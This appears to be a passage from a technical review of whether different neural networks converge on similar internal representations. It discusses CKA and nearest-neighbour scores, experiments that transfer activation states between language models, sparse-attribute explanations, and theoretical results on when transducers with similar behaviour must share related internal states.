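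Shared neighbours are limited evidence that two models share an ontology. One model might group photographs of dogs by the dogs' shape, and another because most of the photographs show grass. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the general point with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs activate an internal state, but so do horses in poor light, correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs. Landau and Keren argue that one also has to know how the system uses the state. Without that knowledge, similarity scores support only the claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures.

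### Similarity before training

Shuffling captions tests whether two representations are related, but not whether training made them so. Researchers can test the effect of training by comparing trained models with copies that still have random weights. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made this comparison for 14 language models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, made it for one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, using words.

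| Study and score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang, nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

The models had more similar representations before training than after it, so a CKA of 0.612 between the trained models doesn't show that training made their representations similar.

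The drop also doesn't show that training produced no convergence. Two students who copy a textbook word for word produce identical texts. If each then writes a summary, their texts will differ more, even if both have picked out the same main point. Usama and Chang conclude that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and data, but the scores can't separate that from similarity in what the models learned.

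Chance may also account for part of the difference in CKA. Models of this size typically represent an input by a few thousand numbers. If two models represented 800 inputs by random lists of 3,000 numbers, the rough formula would give a CKA of 0.79. Random weights may produce activity closer to such noise than trained weights do. Chance can't explain the nearest-neighbour result, because it gives a score of only about 0.006 there.

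Cárdenas Piepereit found the opposite for nearest neighbours, and attributed the low CKA of the trained pair to a few very large activations that dominate the calculation. The two studies used different models, inputs and ways of extracting representations, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The nearest-neighbour evidence on whether training makes language models more alike is mixed.

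Usama and Chang also found that the similarity between models' representations depends on the layer. They divided each model at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers, CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906), so similar representations did not imply similar answers.

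Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. This would fit Huh and colleagues' idea that demanding tasks leave fewer solutions, but it is an explanation after the fact. The raw values are hard to interpret because each group contained only about 200 problems, and with so few, even random lists of 3,000 numbers would have a CKA of about 0.94. The nearest-neighbour scores, which are less affected by this bias, also showed the overall difference between hard and easy problems.

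### Moving a representation between models

A more direct test is to put one model's representation into another model and see whether the second can use it. Cárdenas Piepereit tried this with Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, which process text from left to right, and FLAN-T5, whose encoder can use the words on both sides of each word. A small network learned to translate one model's internal state into another's. The test checked whether the translated state was closer to the second model's own state for the same question than to its states for the other 19 questions.

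Translation between the three left-to-right models picked the right question 45% to 50% of the time, while translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did so 5% of the time, which is chance level. This suggests that architecture matters, but FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective and was the only model of its kind. CKA was higher among the left-to-right models than between any of them and FLAN-T5, but nearest-neighbour scores did not distinguish these two kinds of pairs.

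Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated states into a model while it was generating text. With states translated from Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text matched the original question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. Neither of the two pairs that targeted Mistral showed an effect, although translation into Mistral had worked about as well. Even the successful matches were loose. For example, a state from "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle. The p-value for the Qwen2 to Phi-3 pair was 0.047, but the evidence is weaker than that because the 30 trials repeated ten questions three times each and so were not independent.

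### What trained models might share

Huh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for convergence that doesn't involve simplicity. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under ideal conditions, the inner product of two representations then equals, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If they do so four times as often as chance predicts, the value is log 4. If pictures and captions both recorded every event without losing information, they would have the same pattern of co-occurrence, and networks trained on either would learn the same inner products. Real captions do lose information. But Huh and colleagues found that co-occurrence in pictures and in text gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled the arrangement in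 human perception.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains most models, partly because co-occurrence may differ between data sets and not all networks learn this way. They propose that models share a sparse relationship between objects and attributes, which means that each object has only a few of the many possible attributes. A representation is then roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus noise:

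$$\text{representation} \approx \sum_{\text{attributes of the object}} \text{weight} \times \text{direction} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog has the attributes "animal", "furry" and "outdoors", one of a cat has "animal", "furry" and "indoors", and one of a bus has "vehicle", "wheeled" and "outdoors". The dog shares two attributes with the cat and one with the bus. Two models may weight the attributes differently and so produce different distances, but as long as the weights don't vary too much, both will place the dog nearer to the cat. This would explain why Gröger and colleagues found similar neighbours across models but not similar distances.

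To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each representation from a few features. Theirs had 16,384 features, with 32 to 128 active at a time. Across 30 kinds of representation, neighbours usually matched better between models when the researchers used these features instead of the original activity, especially when they compared pictures with text.

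The autoencoder imposes sparsity, so these results don't show that the models are biased toward sparse descriptions. But the features of different models matched far better than they did when the researchers shuffled the objects, so the method alone doesn't explain the match.

They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones. The pattern is consistent with noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common has half the noise. Some of the remaining disagreement between models may therefore come from limited data rather than different ontologies.

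### Separating the possible causes

Similar representations in large models have several possible explanations, because the models resemble each other in many ways. Many train on overlapping text and pictures from the internet. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 paper in which Zeyu Li and others found that overlap in data and tasks makes representations more similar. Laure Ciernik and colleagues reported in 2024 that similar training objectives also increase similarity. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim to imitate human performance and choose designs that suit the available hardware, so models might converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

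| Study | Training data | Architecture | Objective | Choice of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Varied, but not separately | Varied, but not separately | Varied, but not separately | Compared several |
| Gröger and colleagues | No control | Corrected scores for width and depth | No control | Corrected several for chance |
| Usama and Chang | No control | Compared trained with untrained models | No control | Compared several |
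| Cárdenas Piepereit | No control | Compared one pair with untrained copies | Not separated from architecture | Compared three |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Adjusted for amount, not overlap | Adjusted for size, depth and width | Adjusted for broad type | Compared several |

None of these studies isolates a simplicity bias as the cause of similar representations. Huh and colleagues' comparisons of weaker and stronger models can't, because larger models also have more capacity and often train on more data. Bangachev and colleagues describe a proof that the bias of gradient descent produces similar representations in linear networks. But in that proof, every layer has the same features up to rotation and scale, so the proof is a poor guide to deep networks.

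A better test would keep the data, architecture and objective the same and change only the strength of the bias. Mingard and colleagues did this in studying the functions that networks learn, by giving the networks larger starting weights. An equivalent experiment on representations would test whether networks with a weaker bias also learn less similar ones.

### When similar behaviour requires related states

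In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks when systems with nearly the same behaviour must have related internal states. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs. For example, one transducer prints its current digit, 0 or 1, at each step, then switches to the other digit if the action is "continue" and keeps the same one if it is "stay". This takes only two states. A version with two copies of each state behaves in the same way, and merging the copies gives the two-state version.

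Such a merger is not always possible. Cifuentes proves that for some simple behaviours, different transducers produce exactly the same outputs with the same probabilities, yet no single transducer captures the structure of all of them, even approximately. Equal predictions therefore do not lead to a shared ontology for these behaviours.

Representations can converge when the models are the smallest linear transducers that produce a given behaviour. A linear transducer's states are vectors, and its updates are linear. The behaviour can be written as a table with a row for every history of actions and outputs, a column for every possible continuation, and the probability of each combination in the cells. The number of linearly independent rows is the smallest number of dimensions that can produce the behaviour. All linear transducers of that size that produce it are the same up to a change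 of coordinates. This minimum depends only on the predictions, whereas the length of the shortest program also depends on the reference machine.

Suppose a second system's predictions differ from the first's by at most ε for every sequence of actions, however long. If ε is small enough and the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, a linear map translates the second system's smallest version into the first's with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends on the first system's behaviour. For the transducer that prints 0s and 1s, Γ = 3, so predictions that differ by at most 0.01 give a translation error of at most 0.06.

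Cifuentes also considers predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the history provides. The smallest one groups histories into the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions. For these transducers, a small overall difference in behaviour does not guarantee similar states. Suppose two systems each begin with a 1 once in a thousand runs, and otherwise print 0s forever. After a first 1, one system prints only 0s and the other only 1s. No event differs in probability by more than 0.001 between them, but the second system needs a state for printing 1s forever, which the first lacks.

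The guarantee holds again if the predictions are close after every possible history, including rare ones. They must differ by less than half the smallest gap between the predictions of any two states. In one of Cifuentes's examples with three outputs, that gap is 1/6, so differences below 1/12 are small enough. High average accuracy, like that of the network that predicted orbits, does not meet this condition.

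Like the theorem on natural latents, these results don't require learners to compare program lengths. But the linear result assumes that both systems use the fewest possible dimensions, and trained networks may not. A larger linear system can still be translated into the smallest one, but Cifuentes found no limit on the error that holds for all larger systems. Some experiments have found predictive states in transformers. Cifuentes suggests testing for the linear kind by training networks on data from known linear transducers and checking whether the same structure appears inside them.
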